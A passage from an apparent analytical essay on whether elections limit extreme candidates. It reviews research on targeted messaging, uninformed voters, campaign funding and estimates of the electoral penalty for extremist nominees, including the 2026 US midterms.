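It is also unclear whether such promises become policy. Glaeser and colleagues argue that a party that takes an extreme position to win votes will do less in office than it promised. Between 1970 and 2000, American party platforms on abortion moved far apart, yet there were 313 abortions per 1,000 live births in years with a Democratic president and 294 in years with a Republican, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On taxes, the platforms sounded alike but the parties governed differently. Glaeser and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a president has limited control over the number of abortions. If this pattern holds, though, promises targeted at supporters make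 campaigns more extreme than the governments that follow.

### When messages leak or miss

A candidate can court responsive groups in public, since the weighted average above assumes that everyone sees the platform. The other two methods need separate audiences, so a rival can counter them by exposing the messages. If x is 0.1 in Titova's example, the rival only has to show the left-hand group that the policy lies to the right of the status quo. Titova cites earlier models in which both candidates can target equally well, with the result that all the information comes out and people vote as if fully informed. Selective disclosure therefore gives one side an advantage only if it has better data or technology than the other.

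Publishing every advertisement would have the same effect if it happened before the vote. Facebook released 1,433 targeted advertisements by Vote Leave, the main campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, but only two years after the 2016 referendum.

Copying is a less reliable remedy. When both parties court the same responsive groups, copying removes any advantage, but policy still shifts toward what those groups want. If both parties privately appeal to the same conservative audience, copying makes both of them extreme.

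Groups also overlap, so some people receive messages meant for others. In Titova's example, a right-hand voter who sees the left-hand group's message learns that x is at most 0.2 and won't support the challenger. The challenger has 60% of the vote, so he keeps his majority only if fewer than a third of right-hand voters see that message. Left-hand voters who see the right-hand group's message still support him, because it gives them no new information.

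In *Echo Chambers*, Giovanniello (2021) models voters who can tell friends what they learn about candidates. They share useful information only with friends who lean to the same party and hold fairly similar views, so a message is unlikely to reach the people it would alarm. But parties don't always gain by advertising to their own side. When voters have few like-minded friends, the parties in the model advertise to voters who lean towards the opponent, since their own supporters would vote for them anyway.

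Campaigns also misjudge who belongs to which group. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner (2013) ran survey experiments on messages that pander to a particular group. Members of the group rarely preferred such a message to a general one, and people outside it who received it by mistake rated the candidate lower, by enough to cancel the gain. If a wrongly addressed message loses as much support as a correct one wins, a campaign must address more than half of its messages correctly to come out ahead. If it loses twice as much, the campaign must address more than two-thirds correctly. The experiments measured survey answers rather than votes, and they don't settle how much tailored messages gain in real campaigns. But the penalty should be larger for an extreme promise than for a bland one, because people outside the group have more to object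 to.

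## The case that poorly informed voters cannot enforce the limit

A voter can punish a candidate for being extreme only if she notices that he is. In the textbook model everyone knows both platforms, but real voters often don't. *Partisan Politics and Aggregation Failure with Ignorant Voters* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2004) cites an American survey from 1990 and 1991 in which only 57% of voters could put the two main parties in the right order from left to right, and only 45% could do so on federal spending.

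The 2024 panel study found that voters in general elections can tell roughly where candidates stand from their party labels. But a label indicates only the position of a typical nominee, so voters who rely on it can't tell when a candidate is much more extreme than the rest of his party.

Suppose that a party usually nominates someone at 0.6 on the bell curve used earlier, and that the rival stands at −0.6, so that they tie. This year the party's nominee stands at 1.2. If every voter noticed, the halfway point would move from 0 to 0.3 and he would get 38% of the vote. If only a quarter notice, and the rest assume from his party label that he stands at 0.6, he gets 47%. He still loses, as the theorem predicts, but by moving away from the median he has lost 3 points instead of 12. A modest non-policy advantage, or a good year for his party, can make up 3 points.

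### Do the errors cancel?

The usual defence of elections with ignorant voters is that their mistakes cancel out. Suppose a million people vote and 900,000 of them toss a coin. The other 100,000 know the platforms and prefer the candidate nearer their median by 55% to 45%, which gives her a lead of 10,000 votes. The coin tosses typically produce a margin of only about 950 votes either way, so she is practically certain to win. The informed tenth decides the result, and the only remaining question is whether its median matches that of the other voters.

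The defence holds only if the errors are almost perfectly balanced, though. If the uninformed favour the other candidate by just 50.6% to 49.4%, he leads by 10,800 votes among them and wins.

Larry Bartels's *Uninformed Votes* (1996) used surveys from the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to estimate how each person would have voted if they had been as well informed as the best-informed people of the same age, sex, income and so on. An individual's chance of backing a given candidate differed from this estimate by about 10 percentage points on average. Much of the difference cancelled out across the electorate, leaving about 3 points. Incumbent presidents did almost 5 points better than they would have done with well-informed voters, and Democrats almost 2 points better.

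Bartels's method assumes that uninformed voters would think like their better-informed neighbours if they learned more. This is hard to check, since people who follow politics may differ in other ways. He also didn't measure whether ignorance favours extreme candidates. But an incumbent with a 5-point advantage could use it to take a more extreme position. Against a rival at the median of the bell curve, the incumbent could stand about 0.25 standard deviations away from it. That loosens the limit, but it is well short of 0.67, the middle of the incumbent's own side.

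### Votes that money can move

Voters' errors stop cancelling out when campaign spending pushes them in one direction. In Baron's *Electoral Competition with Informed and Uninformed Voters* (1994), candidates raise money by choosing policies that benefit interest groups, then spend it to win over voters who don't know what those policies are. Informed voters still vote on policy, so each candidate has to weigh the informed votes lost against the uninformed votes gained.

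A simple model, with a vote formula adapted from *Public Funding of Political Parties* (Ortuno-Ortín and Schultz, 2005), shows the trade-off between staying near the median voter and raising money. Voters are spread evenly on a line from 0 to 100, so the median is at 50. Informed voters choose the nearer platform. The other 40% are uninformed and divide in proportion to what each campaign spends. Each candidate stays on her own half of the line. She has $1 million whatever she promises, and donors at her end add $100,000 for every point she moves towards them.

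If both candidates stand at 50, they tie. If the left-hand candidate then moves to 40, the halfway point between them falls to 45, so she gets 45% of the informed voters, or 27% of all votes. But she now has $2 million against her opponent's $1 million, so she also gets two thirds of the uninformed voters, or another 26.7% of all votes. She wins with 53.7%.

The other candidate has the same reason to move out. Let u be the share of uninformed voters and x the distance of both candidates from 50. One further step outwards costs a candidate (1 − u)/2 percentage points among the informed and gains her 2.5u/(1 + x/10) among the uninformed. The two are equal when

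x = 50u/(1 − u) − 10.

| Uninformed voters | Distance from the median | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 47.5 and 52.5 |
| 30% | 11.4 | 38.6 and 61.4 |
| 40% | 23.3 | 26.7 and 73.3 |
| 50% | 40 | 10 and 90 |

As Baron found, the platforms separate only once enough voters are uninformed, and then move further apart as the uninformed share grows. The median voter then loses control of the outcome. With 40% uninformed, a candidate who went back to 50 while her rival stayed at 73.3 would win 62% of the informed voters but only 23% of the uninformed, and would lose by 46 to 54.

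This result depends partly on the type of policy, however. Baron obtained it for what he calls particularistic policies, which benefit particular groups. For collective policies, he found that both candidates take the informed voters' median position and receive no contributions. Ignorance then only shifts the limit from the median of all voters to the median of informed voters. If informed voters are richer or older than the rest, policy suits richer or older people, but a candidate far from the informed voters' median still loses.

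The donors must also want something extreme. American donors seem to push candidates toward the center in general elections, since they give less to extreme nominees. Money from other sources weakens the donors' influence. If each candidate in the example started with $3 million, they would stand at 46.7 and 53.3.

Ortuno-Ortín and Schultz show that the way campaigns are funded can reverse the effect of uninformed voters. The parties in their model have policy preferences of their own, so they take different positions even when all voters are informed. If campaign funds are fixed, having 40% of voters uninformed makes the gap between the parties 1.67 times as wide as it would be with a fully informed electorate. But in many European countries the state funds parties according to their vote share. A party that moderates then gains votes, which bring it more money, which wins it more votes.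 If this feedback is strong enough, the parties stand closer together than they would if every voter were informed.

Advertising may also inform voters. In *Political Competition with Campaign Contributions and Informative Advertising*, donors pay for advertisements that reveal candidates' ideologies, and limits on contributions make moderate voters worse off and members of interest groups better off. Whether campaign money loosens the limit on extreme outcomes therefore depends heavily on how advertisements affect the people who see them.

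Voters may also start to look at platforms when the platforms are far enough apart. Balart, Casas and Troumpounis (2022) model this in *Technological change, campaign spending and polarization*. The parties deliberately move apart because a wide gap leaves fewer voters to win over with expensive advertising. The gap is wider when advertising is more effective or voters are slower to notice differences, but cheaper advertising does not change it. In a later version with turnout, *Mobilization with polarization and campaign spending*, Balart, Casas and colleagues (2025) find that a party still improves its chance of winning by moving towards the centre. It stays away from the centre to save money, so the model gives an extreme party no advantage over a moderate one.

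### Candidates who know more than voters

Voters who can't see a candidate's platform may still be able to infer it. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a candidate who must choose between a moderate policy and a partisan one that he prefers. His rival's policy is fixed and known, and the median voter ranks it between those two policies. Some voters see his choice and the rest have to guess.

If everyone knows how opinion is distributed, a large electorate almost always gets the moderate policy, however few voters see which policy the candidate chose. If all the uninformed voters trusted him, he would win with either policy and would choose the partisan one. Their support therefore settles at a level where he also needs the informed voters, who reject the partisan policy. So ignorance of platforms alone doesn't loosen the limit.

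A candidate can sometimes win with a partisan policy if he has private polls and voters don't know how everyone else feels. Suppose 30% of voters see his policy. Among the rest, 80% support him in one case and 60% in another. If he promises the partisan policy, he loses all the informed voters and gets 56% of the total vote in the first case and 42% in the second. He therefore offers the partisan policy in the first case and the moderate one in the second. Voters can't tell the two cases apart, so they can't hold him to moderation in both.

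Oddly, a candidate in the model who cares mostly about winning is more likely to end up with the partisan policy than one with strong convictions. Voters consider what he would do in a race close enough for their own vote to matter, and an office-seeker would avoid the partisan policy in such a race. They therefore trust him and give him a comfortable lead, which lets him adopt that policy. In the published version, Gul and Pesendorfer (2009), *Partisan politics and election failure with ignorant voters*, voters also prefer one candidate's personality. The more appealing candidate can then win with a partisan policy even though every voter prefers his opponent's policy.

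Few people in a mass election reason about close races in this way, so the office-seeker result deserves little weight. The personality result is more believable, since a voter who doesn't know the policies has to judge the candidates on something else. The remedy in the 2004 version is also realistic. Letting the candidate advertise his own position changes nothing if he mostly wants to win, but a rival who can credibly expose it may restore the moderate outcome. Rivals usually try to do this, and an extreme position gives them more to criticize.

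### Who pays attention

People put more effort into following politics when they have more at stake. *Electoral Competition with Rationally Inattentive Voters* (Matějka and Tabellini, 2021) models voters who choose how closely to watch each candidate. If voters' losses grow at an increasing rate as policy moves away from what they want, a small change in policy matters most to voters who are far from that policy. Voters with extreme views therefore watch most closely, and candidates who want to win cater to them.

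Suppose 80% of voters prefer a policy of 0 and 20% prefer 1, and each voter's loss is the squared distance between the policy and their preference. Voting is probabilistic, as described earlier, so personal leanings also affect votes. If all voters are equally attentive, both candidates choose the average, 0.2. If attention grows in proportion to distance from the platforms, they choose 0.33. If the 20% were split equally between −1 and 1, the extra attention at each end would cancel out and both candidates would choose 0. Attentive extremists therefore move policy only when one side has more of them or has them further out.

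Matějka and Tabellini find in American survey data that people with more extreme policy views say they pay more attention to politics. This fits their theory, though people may also become extreme because they follow politics closely. The theory also rests on the assumption about losses that Martin Osborne doubted in the case of turnout.

The candidates can also take different positions if one of them gets less media coverage and opinion is lopsided. The less-covered candidate appeals to attentive voters at one extreme, while the better-known one stays nearer the centre. This matches the finding that challengers for Congress take more extreme positions than incumbents, and voters seem to punish little-known challengers less for doing so. But the limit on extreme outcomes still holds, because the more extreme candidate is still more likely to lose.

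### Following the leader

These voters have a fixed ideal point and lack only information. A deeper objection is that many people choose a politician first and then adopt the politician's opinions.

In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz used surveys that interviewed the same people several times, so he could see whether their policy views or their choice of candidate came first. When voters learned where the candidates stood on a prominent issue, few switched to the candidate who agreed with them. Many more changed their own view to match the candidate they already supported. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), by Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope, tested the same question with an experiment. Because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on a range of issues, they could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal policy and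 others that he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans tended to follow him in either direction, as did self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

When voters adopt a leader's views, the effect on the limit depends on which voters do so. Suppose seven voters sit at 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8, and the right-hand leader moves out to 10. If the voters at 6, 7 and 8 all follow him, the median stays at 4 and he still loses to a rival at 4, because he has kept his own supporters but won nobody over. If the voter at 4 likes him for some other reason and adopts his views as well, the median jumps from 4 to 10. The theorem still holds, but it no longer limits how extreme he can be.

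The followers in Barber and Pope's study were mostly loyal Republicans, so they resemble the first case. Lenz's evidence covers ordinary voters and is more troubling. But people in the 2024 panel did move towards candidates after learning that they agreed with them. Voters also turn against leaders. The polling analyst G. Elliott Morris noted in Boston Review in 2026 that net approval of the US immigration enforcement agency fell from +16 to −20 within a year, as Trump's deportations became visible. Opinion is therefore less fixed than the theorem implies, but leaders are only one influence on it.

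### Voters with mixed views

Many studies place people on the left-right line by how often they give liberal or conservative answers. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, objects that these scores measure how consistent people's views are across issues, not how moderate those views are. Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians* gives the example of an uncle who wants to nationalise health care and to jail gay people. His average position is near the centre, but a moderate Republican in Congress is far from him on both issues.

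Such a voter would seem to have no use for centrist candidates, but that depends on how his losses grow. Put his ideals at −1 on health care and +1 on gay rights, and suppose each candidate takes the same position, t, on both. With squared losses he loses

(t + 1)² + (t − 1)² = 2t² + 2,

which is smallest at t = 0. He votes just as a true centrist would. If losses grow in proportion to distance, he loses (1 + t) + (1 − t) = 2 wherever the candidate stands between −1 and 1. He is then indifferent between a moderate and an extremist, and something other than policy will decide his vote. Under either assumption, a candidate who shared his mixture would please him most. Mixed voters therefore loosen the limit to the extent that their losses are closer to proportional than to squared, or that candidates can copy their mixture.

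A recent survey casts doubt on whether people in the middle want centrist politics. Morris (2026), in *Only 8% of "moderates" actually want moderation*, reports that the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans what their ideal party would argue for, and used a language model to sort the answers into five groups. Of all respondents, 30% fell into the left group, 25% into the right, 21% into a group concerned with affordability, 17% into an anti-system group and 7% into the moderate one. Only 8% of self-described moderates asked for a moderate party, the same share as among people who had switched between the parties' presidential candidates from 2020 to 2024.

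This survey evidence is weaker than it looks because respondents were not asked to choose between candidates. Few people would answer "moderation" if asked what a party should fight for, but someone who wants cheaper housing may still vote against a candidate she finds too radical. Morris grants that self-described moderates might reward candidates who seem less extreme.

The anti-system group is a more serious problem for the theorem. In *Meet America's new swing voter*, Morris describes a working paper by Christopher Williams and Leon Kockaya on voters who distrust both parties and think elites have rigged the system. Trump won many of them in 2016 and 2024, including a lot with progressive views. For these voters, a candidate's hostility to the system works like a non-policy advantage.

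### Are there real centrists?

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023) reply most directly in *Moderates*, where they tried to separate real centrists from people who only look like them. A real centrist might oppose both raising the minimum wage to $20 an hour and cutting it to $5. The first answer counts as conservative and the second as liberal, but both fit a single position on the left-right line. Someone who answers at random, or who holds strong views in both directions, should produce a different pattern over many questions.

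Fowler and colleagues applied this idea to surveys of more than 280,000 Americans between 2012 and 2018. Almost three quarters had views that fitted the line, and most of these people were moderate. About one in five held a mixture of views that did not fit, and the rest seemed to be guessing. In House elections, the candidates' ideology affected moderates' votes four to five times as much as the votes of liberals and conservatives. Incumbency also affected moderates' votes two to three times as much, so they are easier to win over by means other than ideology.

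Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in an article also called *"Moderates"*, dispute the classification. The statistical model can place people who fit the line anywhere along it, but it gives everyone with mixed views the same profile. If that profile is liberal on economics and conservative on social questions, a person with the opposite mixture doesn't match it, and the model will often class him as a centrist. They found this error in simulated surveys, where they knew the true answers, and saw signs of it in real ones. The estimate of three quarters is therefore probably too high, and some of the people it counts as moderates are like the uncle.

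Their criticism does less damage to the finding about votes. The limit works as long as people in the middle turn against candidates who move away from the centre, even if those people don't hold centrist views on each issue. Mixed voters turn against such candidates if they have squared losses, but not if they have proportional losses. The middle group as a whole reacted to ideology much more than committed partisans did, so it can't consist mainly of mixed voters with proportional losses. But partisans barely react to how extreme their own candidate is, so even four or five times their response might amount to few votes.

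## How many votes extreme candidates lose

In the textbook model, the candidate further from the median voter always loses. In real elections that candidate can still win, depending partly on the size of the extremist penalty, which is the share of the general-election vote that a party loses by nominating the more extreme of its candidates. If the penalty is large, a party that wants to win has to nominate someone near the median voter, but a good campaign or a famous name can make up for a penalty of only a point or two.

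Academic studies mostly measure the penalty for extremism in points of vote share, while election analysts mostly use the margin between the candidates. In a two-way race, a candidate who drops from 50% to 48% loses two points of vote share but four points of margin, because her rival gains the two points she loses. A penalty of nine points of margin is therefore the same as one of 4.5 points of vote share.

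### Close primaries

A party's more extreme nominees tend to run in different districts from its moderates, so directly comparing their results would mix the effect of the candidate with the effect of the district. *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (Hall 2015) avoids this problem by using close primaries. For US House races from 1980 to 2010, it compares a party's November results when its more extreme candidate barely won the nomination with its results when that candidate barely lost.

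Like Schönenberger, Hall estimated candidates' positions from their donors and called the more extreme of the top two the "extremist", although both usually stand on the same side of the district's median voter. To make sure the two differed enough, he kept only the 252 primaries with the widest gaps, half of the total. In each, the two candidates were at least about a third as far apart as the median Democrat and the median Republican in the House of 2011–2012.

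When the extremist won the nomination, the party's vote share fell by 9 to 13 percentage points (8 to 12 in the main set of estimates), and its chance of winning the seat fell by 35 to 54 points. The other party won so often that nominating the more extreme Republican made the voting record of the district's representative in the next Congress more liberal on average, and nominating the more extreme Democrat made it more conservative. The electoral damage lasted at least eight years, which Hall attributes to the other party's incumbency advantage.

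The penalty varied greatly with the district. In races with no incumbent, an extreme nominee cut the party's chance of winning by 49 points. In districts where the party's presidential candidates usually got at least 60% of the vote, the drop was only about 8 points, which Hall regards as close to nothing. By that 60% standard, about half of House districts were safe for one party or the other in 2008.

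These figures are imprecise. The estimate that relies most heavily on very close primaries uses 83 races and shows a loss of 12 points, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The comparison also captures other differences between the two candidates. If moderates tend to be more experienced, or raise more money in the autumn, a party that rejects one will lose votes even if voters don't care about her views. The estimate is therefore the right figure for a party deciding whom to nominate, but it may overstate how strongly voters react to policy. Errors in the donor scores probably make the measured penalty too small. Within each party the scores match later voting records only moderately well (the correlation is 0.66 for Democrats and 0.56 for Republicans), so Hall must have labelled the more moderate candidate as the extremist in some pairs.

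### The 2025 correction

In 2018, Hall and Daniel Thompson applied the same method to House races from 2006 to 2014. They reported that an extreme nominee greatly reduced the party's share of both the vote and turnout, which suggests that extremists mainly bring out the other side's voters.

Hall and Thompson (2025) withdrew both results in *Revising 'Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?'* after the political scientist Adam Bonica wrote to them about a flaw in the comparison. In districts where the extremist had barely won the nomination, the party's previous presidential candidate had done about 6 to 12 points worse than in districts where the moderate had barely won. This gap was about as large as the penalty that Hall and Thompson had attributed to extremist nominees, so the apparent penalty may have reflected the party's existing weakness in those districts.

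Hall and Thompson had not checked the presidential vote because it was harder to collect by district, and they had assumed that past House results would be enough. They attribute the imbalance to the small number of close primaries between a moderate and an extremist in each election. In several of these years, groups of extreme nominees happened to run in places where the party was already weak. With thousands of close primaries, such accidents would even out, but the 2018 study had at most 234.

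Hall and Thompson then repeated the estimates, allowing for the presidential vote. They did the same for a longer run of House races and found no such imbalance before 2006. Each row of the table gives the range across four ways of fitting the data.

| House races | Adjusted for | Vote share lost with the extremist |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2014 | Previous presidential vote | 1 to 15 points |
| 2006–2014 | Previous presidential vote and election year | 0 to 3 points |
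| 1980–2004 | Presidential vote in the same year | 4 to 5 points |
| 1980–2012 | Presidential vote in the same year | 4 to 5 points |

The loss in the party's share of turnout shrank in the same way, to 3 to 4 points with the first adjustment and 1 to 2 points with both, mostly too little to distinguish from zero. Hall and Thompson warn against reading much into any of the adjusted figures for 2006–2014, because a comparison this unbalanced is hard to correct by adjustment. They conclude that nobody should rely on the 2018 results on votes or turnout, or use them as evidence that the penalty has stayed large in recent years.

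The best close-primary estimate for the House is now a loss of 4 to 5 points for 1980–2012. That is about half of what Hall found in 2015, although the two aren't strictly comparable. The longer series has 905 races, compared with 252 in the earlier study, so it probably includes many pairs of candidates whose positions were closer together, which alone would reduce the average. The adjustment may also remove a little of the real effect, because an unpopular House nominee could reduce the vote for the party's presidential candidate too. Even so, losing 4 to 5 points of vote share changes the margin by 8 to 10 points, enough to decide most competitive races.

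### Following many races over time

Hall and Thompson now recommend relying more on studies that use every contested race over many years and adjust statistically for how partisan each district is. These studies have far more data than comparisons of close primaries, but they may overstate the benefit of moderation because candidates choose where to run and what to say. An able politician in a hostile district may both moderate and campaign well, so some of the votes credited to moderation could be due to ability.

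Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* (2025) summarises research by Cassandra Handan-Nader, Andrew Myers and Andrew Hall on state legislative elections from 2000 to 2022. A candidate one standard deviation more moderate got 1.56 percentage points more of the vote. Their comparison of close primaries put the penalty for an extreme nominee at 2 to 5 points, depending on how they measured extremism. The penalty was larger in competitive races, and it halved between 2000 and 2020. More extreme candidates did better in primaries, and that advantage did not shrink.

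Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Kistner (2022) found a similar decline in US House races between 1980 and 2016. By 2010–2016, they could no longer distinguish the overall effect of a candidate's position from zero. Only challengers stopped gaining from moderation, while incumbents gained from it throughout the period.

Canes-Wrone and Kistner suggest that the difference comes from what voters know, because people hear much more about their incumbent than about the challenger. Good Authority adds that the decline of local news has made it harder to learn about challengers. This fits the argument that poorly informed voters rely on the party label, which conceals how extreme a nominee is. It also means we can infer little from the small recent penalty for challengers about how many votes a well-known extreme challenger would lose. Challengers for president or a closely watched Senate seat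 get more scrutiny than ordinary House challengers.

### Same voters, same ballot

Bonica, Rhee and Studen (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of Ideological Persuasion*, compare how candidates of the same party do in different contests on the same ballot, such as those for the Senate, the House and the state legislature. Suppose the Democrat running for the Senate gets 54% in a precinct and the Democrat running for the House gets 52%. The same people cast both sets of votes, so neither turnout nor the politics of the neighbourhood explains the gap. Using precinct results from 2016 to 2022, Bonica and colleagues test whether such gaps are related to the candidates' positions.

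The estimate is based on the midpoint between the two candidates, as in the textbook model. When the midpoint shifted by one standard deviation, the candidate it moved against lost an average of 0.6 points of vote share. If only one candidate moves, the midpoint shifts half as far as she does, so she would have to move two of those standard deviations to lose 0.6 points. This effect is much weaker than the textbook model predicts, and weaker than the close-primary comparisons suggest.

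The measured effect is probably weak partly because of the method. Voters know little about candidates for lower offices beyond the party label, and Bonica and colleagues find that the effect varies with the office and with how much information is available. An average over all contests therefore understates how strongly voters react to extreme candidates in the well-known ones. An extreme candidate at the top of the ballot may also lose her party votes in every contest, and a comparison between contests on the same ballot can't detect a loss that they all share. Bonica and colleagues think that turnout probably matters more than winning over voters through moderation, but their design holds turnout fixed, so it can't test this.

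### Why moving to the middle can seem to gain nothing

Voters can care about policy even if moderation has only a small effect on votes, as Broockman and Kalla (2026) show in *Should Moving to the Middle Win Candidates Votes?*. They asked 6,000 people to choose between hypothetical presidential candidates with randomly varied positions. Candidates gained votes by moving towards the other party's position on issues where their own party's position was unpopular, but gained nothing or lost votes by doing so on issues where their party's position had majority support.

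These effects can cancel out. Suppose 10% of the electorate votes purely on one issue and another 10% purely on a second. Three in ten of the first group prefer the position of the candidate's party on their issue, and seven in ten of the second group do on theirs. If the candidate adopts her opponent's position on an issue, the voters who care about it see no difference between the candidates and split evenly.

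| Candidate adopts the opponent's position on | Votes won | Votes lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue where her party is unpopular | 3.5% | 1.5% | +2 points |
| The issue where her party is popular | 1.5% | 3.5% | −2 points |
| Both issues | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A study comparing candidates who had moved on both issues with candidates who had moved on neither would find no benefit from moderation, even though a fifth of the electorate in the example votes only on policy and a tenth of it has changed sides.

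Most studies use donors or voting records to score candidates on a single scale from left to right. Two candidates may have the same score although one holds unusual positions that most voters like and the other holds unusual positions that most voters hate. The average penalty for an extreme score then falls somewhere between the penalties for these two candidates. It may therefore understate the limit on extreme outcomes, because the theorem predicts heavy losses for candidates who are far from the median voter on the issues that decide votes.

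Advocates of moderation took the paper as support. WelcomeStack's *New Research on How Moderation Works*, from a group that backs centrist Democrats, emphasises that gains on several issues add up. Its example is Jared Golden, a Democrat from Maine who won a district that Trump carried by 10 points. In nine seconds of one advertisement, Golden broke with his party on electric cars, oil and gas, the border and the police. He may also have won votes for reasons unrelated to policy, so the example can't prove the argument. Morris, who is sceptical of the case for moderation, replies in his newsletter, Strength In Numbers (2026), that "moderate" is too vague a label to tell a campaign which positions to change. The experiment supports him on this point as much as it supports his opponents.

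Experiments with hypothetical candidates also make policy positions very easy to see. In *What Do We Learn From a Decade of Candidate Choice Conjoint Experiments?*, Coppock, Blyth and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 243 such experiments from 52 countries, with 434,079 respondents. Policy positions and party affected choices much more than race, gender, age or religion did. In the American experiments, partisans typically preferred an opposing-party candidate who shared their policy views to a candidate of their own party who did not.

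Real partisans rarely behave like that. Highton and Stone found that partisans hardly reacted to how far their own candidate's positions were from theirs. Part of the difference must be that an experiment shows respondents the candidates' positions, while an actual voter sees a name and a party. Respondents can also abandon their party without affecting who wins office. The experiments therefore show how much voters could punish an extreme candidate if they knew her positions and set party loyalty aside, which is an upper bound on what happens in most elections.

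### The dispute over performance scores

Much of the public argument about moderation in the United States concerns scores for individual candidates. Analysts estimate how a typical candidate of the same party would have done in the same race. They treat the difference between that estimate and the actual result as the candidate's own performance and call it "wins above replacement" (WAR), a term from baseball.

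Split Ticket, a group of election analysts, used scores like these in *Moderation and Electoral Overperformance* (2022) to argue that moderates tend to do better than expected. It cautioned that a candidate may do well or badly for many reasons besides ideology, and noted that Barbara Lee, the most liberal incumbent, still beat expectations by two points of margin. Bonica and Jake Grumbach, who think that moderation is overrated, put the gain from it for an individual candidate at one to two points. Morris's rival analysis in Strength In Numbers also finds that more moderate Democrats do better, but he stresses that the effect is small and very uncertain.

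The two sides therefore agree on the direction of the effect but disagree about its size. Much of the difference depends on the baseline used to judge candidates. Suppose a typical Democrat would get 48% in a district where Kamala Harris got only 45% in 2024. A Democrat who gets 48% there did three points better than Harris but no better than a typical Democrat. If moderates often run in places where Harris was especially unpopular, comparing them with her overstates their advantage. Morris made this kind of objection to Split Ticket's use of Harris's results. In The Argument, a Split Ticket analyst defended the scores and complained that Morris readily accepts that extreme nominees such as Blake Masters and Herschel Walker badly hurt the Republicans, but doubts that the same could happen to Democrats.

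Masters and Walker lost Senate races in Arizona and Georgia in 2022. In Georgia, the Republican governor won comfortably on the same ballot, so voters clearly distinguished between the party's candidates. But Walker also had personal scandals and little political experience, so we can't tell from one race how much his positions hurt him. The complaint about consistency is still fair, because anyone who blames extremism for Republican defeats needs a reason to think Democratic voters and candidates are different.

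Matthew Yglesias, a prominent advocate of moderation, argues in Boston Review that Bonica and Grumbach's estimate of one to two points greatly understates what a party would gain if all its candidates moderated together. He says voters increasingly treat a member of Congress as a vote for her party's leaders. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican senator, may appeal to people in Maine, but electing her also helps John Thune, the Senate Republican leader.

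Suppose voters give a candidate's own position one fifth of the weight and her party's position four fifths. If she gains 1.5 points by moderating alone, the same move by the whole party would gain 7.5. These weights are only illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones, and the other party might moderate in response. Likewise, when a party becomes more extreme, all its candidates lose votes, including those whose own positions haven't changed. Comparisons between candidates of the same party miss most of that loss.

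### The 2026 midterms

Democrats gained 41 House seats, eight Senate seats and five governorships in the American elections of November 2026. Candidates from every wing of the party won, so both sides of the debate have new evidence.

Most post-election claims about moderates and progressives come from analysts who chose their method after seeing the results. Michael Caley and Joel Wertheimer avoided this problem by publishing their method on Election Day, before the polls closed. In *What Kinds of Candidates Win Elections?* (2026), they used language models to compare the text of each candidate's website and advertisements with text from House caucuses. Democrats who sounded like the Progressive Caucus counted as on the party's flank, and those who sounded like the centrist Blue Dogs counted as moderate. For Republicans, they used the hard-line Freedom Caucus and the moderate Main Street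 caucus. They then compared candidates of the same party within the same precincts, adjusting for incumbency and fundraising.

In earlier elections, candidates in both parties who sounded more moderate had done better. Caley wrote that he would have preferred a different result, because he agreed on major issues with many of the politicians near the bottom of the table. This makes it less likely that the method reflects what its inventors wanted to find.

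Caley and Wertheimer also named 51 pairs of candidates and predicted which of each pair would do better. In *2026 Election Recap I* (2026), they report that 35 of the 46 predictions they could check were right. Independent coin tosses would do this well about once in 3,700 tries. The races are not fully independent, since candidates in the same state share conditions, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

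Moderates did better, as predicted, but the gap was small. From 2020 to 2024, a typical moderate finished four or five points ahead of a typical candidate on the flank, about three standard deviations away. In 2026 that lead shrank by almost half. Caley and Wertheimer's scores count points of margin, so the 2026 lead was only a little over one point of vote share. Their method measures how candidates present themselves in the last months of a campaign, so a radical with a soothing website would count as moderate. The study is therefore better evidence about the rewards of sounding moderate than about the rewards of being moderate.

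The penalty looks much larger in the Senate races. Jonathan Chait, a journalist who often criticises the left, notes in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *The Left's Election Denial* (2026) that almost every Democratic nominee got a higher share of the vote than Harris had in the same state. The five candidates backed by Bernie Sanders had the four smallest gains in contested races, and one of them, Troy Jackson in Maine, did worse than Harris. The political scientist Alan Abramowitz adjusted for each state's presidential vote and for incumbency. Longman's *I Don't Think Moderates Meaningfully Outperformed Progressives in 2026* (2026) quotes his estimate that progressives' margins were more than nine points worse than expected and moderates' more than six points better. Every progressive did worse than expected and every moderate did better.

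A nine-point difference in margin equals 4.5 points of vote share, close to Hall and Thompson's estimate for 1980–2012. But the whole gap between Abramowitz's progressives and moderates is about 15 points of margin, several times what Caley and Wertheimer found in the same year. The most likely reason is that only 35 Senate seats were up for election, so a few unusual contests could change the averages a lot. Longman accepts that the results probably reflect something real, but objects that sorting candidates into progressives and moderates ignores other influences on each race.

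The left-wing analyst Matt Bruenig sets out these objections more fully in *How Do You Know Which Candidates Performed Well?* (People's Policy Project, 2026). One popular method adds 7.5 points to Harris's share in every state and treats the total as the expected result for a generic Democrat. Bruenig argues that the same gain in points can be a bigger achievement in one state than in another. Raising the party's share from 80% to 90% means winning over half of the voters who weren't already Democrats, while raising it from 20% to 30% means winning over an eighth of them. The method also treats every Republican candidate as generic. Jackson was running against Collins, who had been in the Senate for 30 years, while James Talarico in Texas faced Ken Paxton, who had a history of scandal. The score would credit or blame the Democrats for their opponents' qualities.

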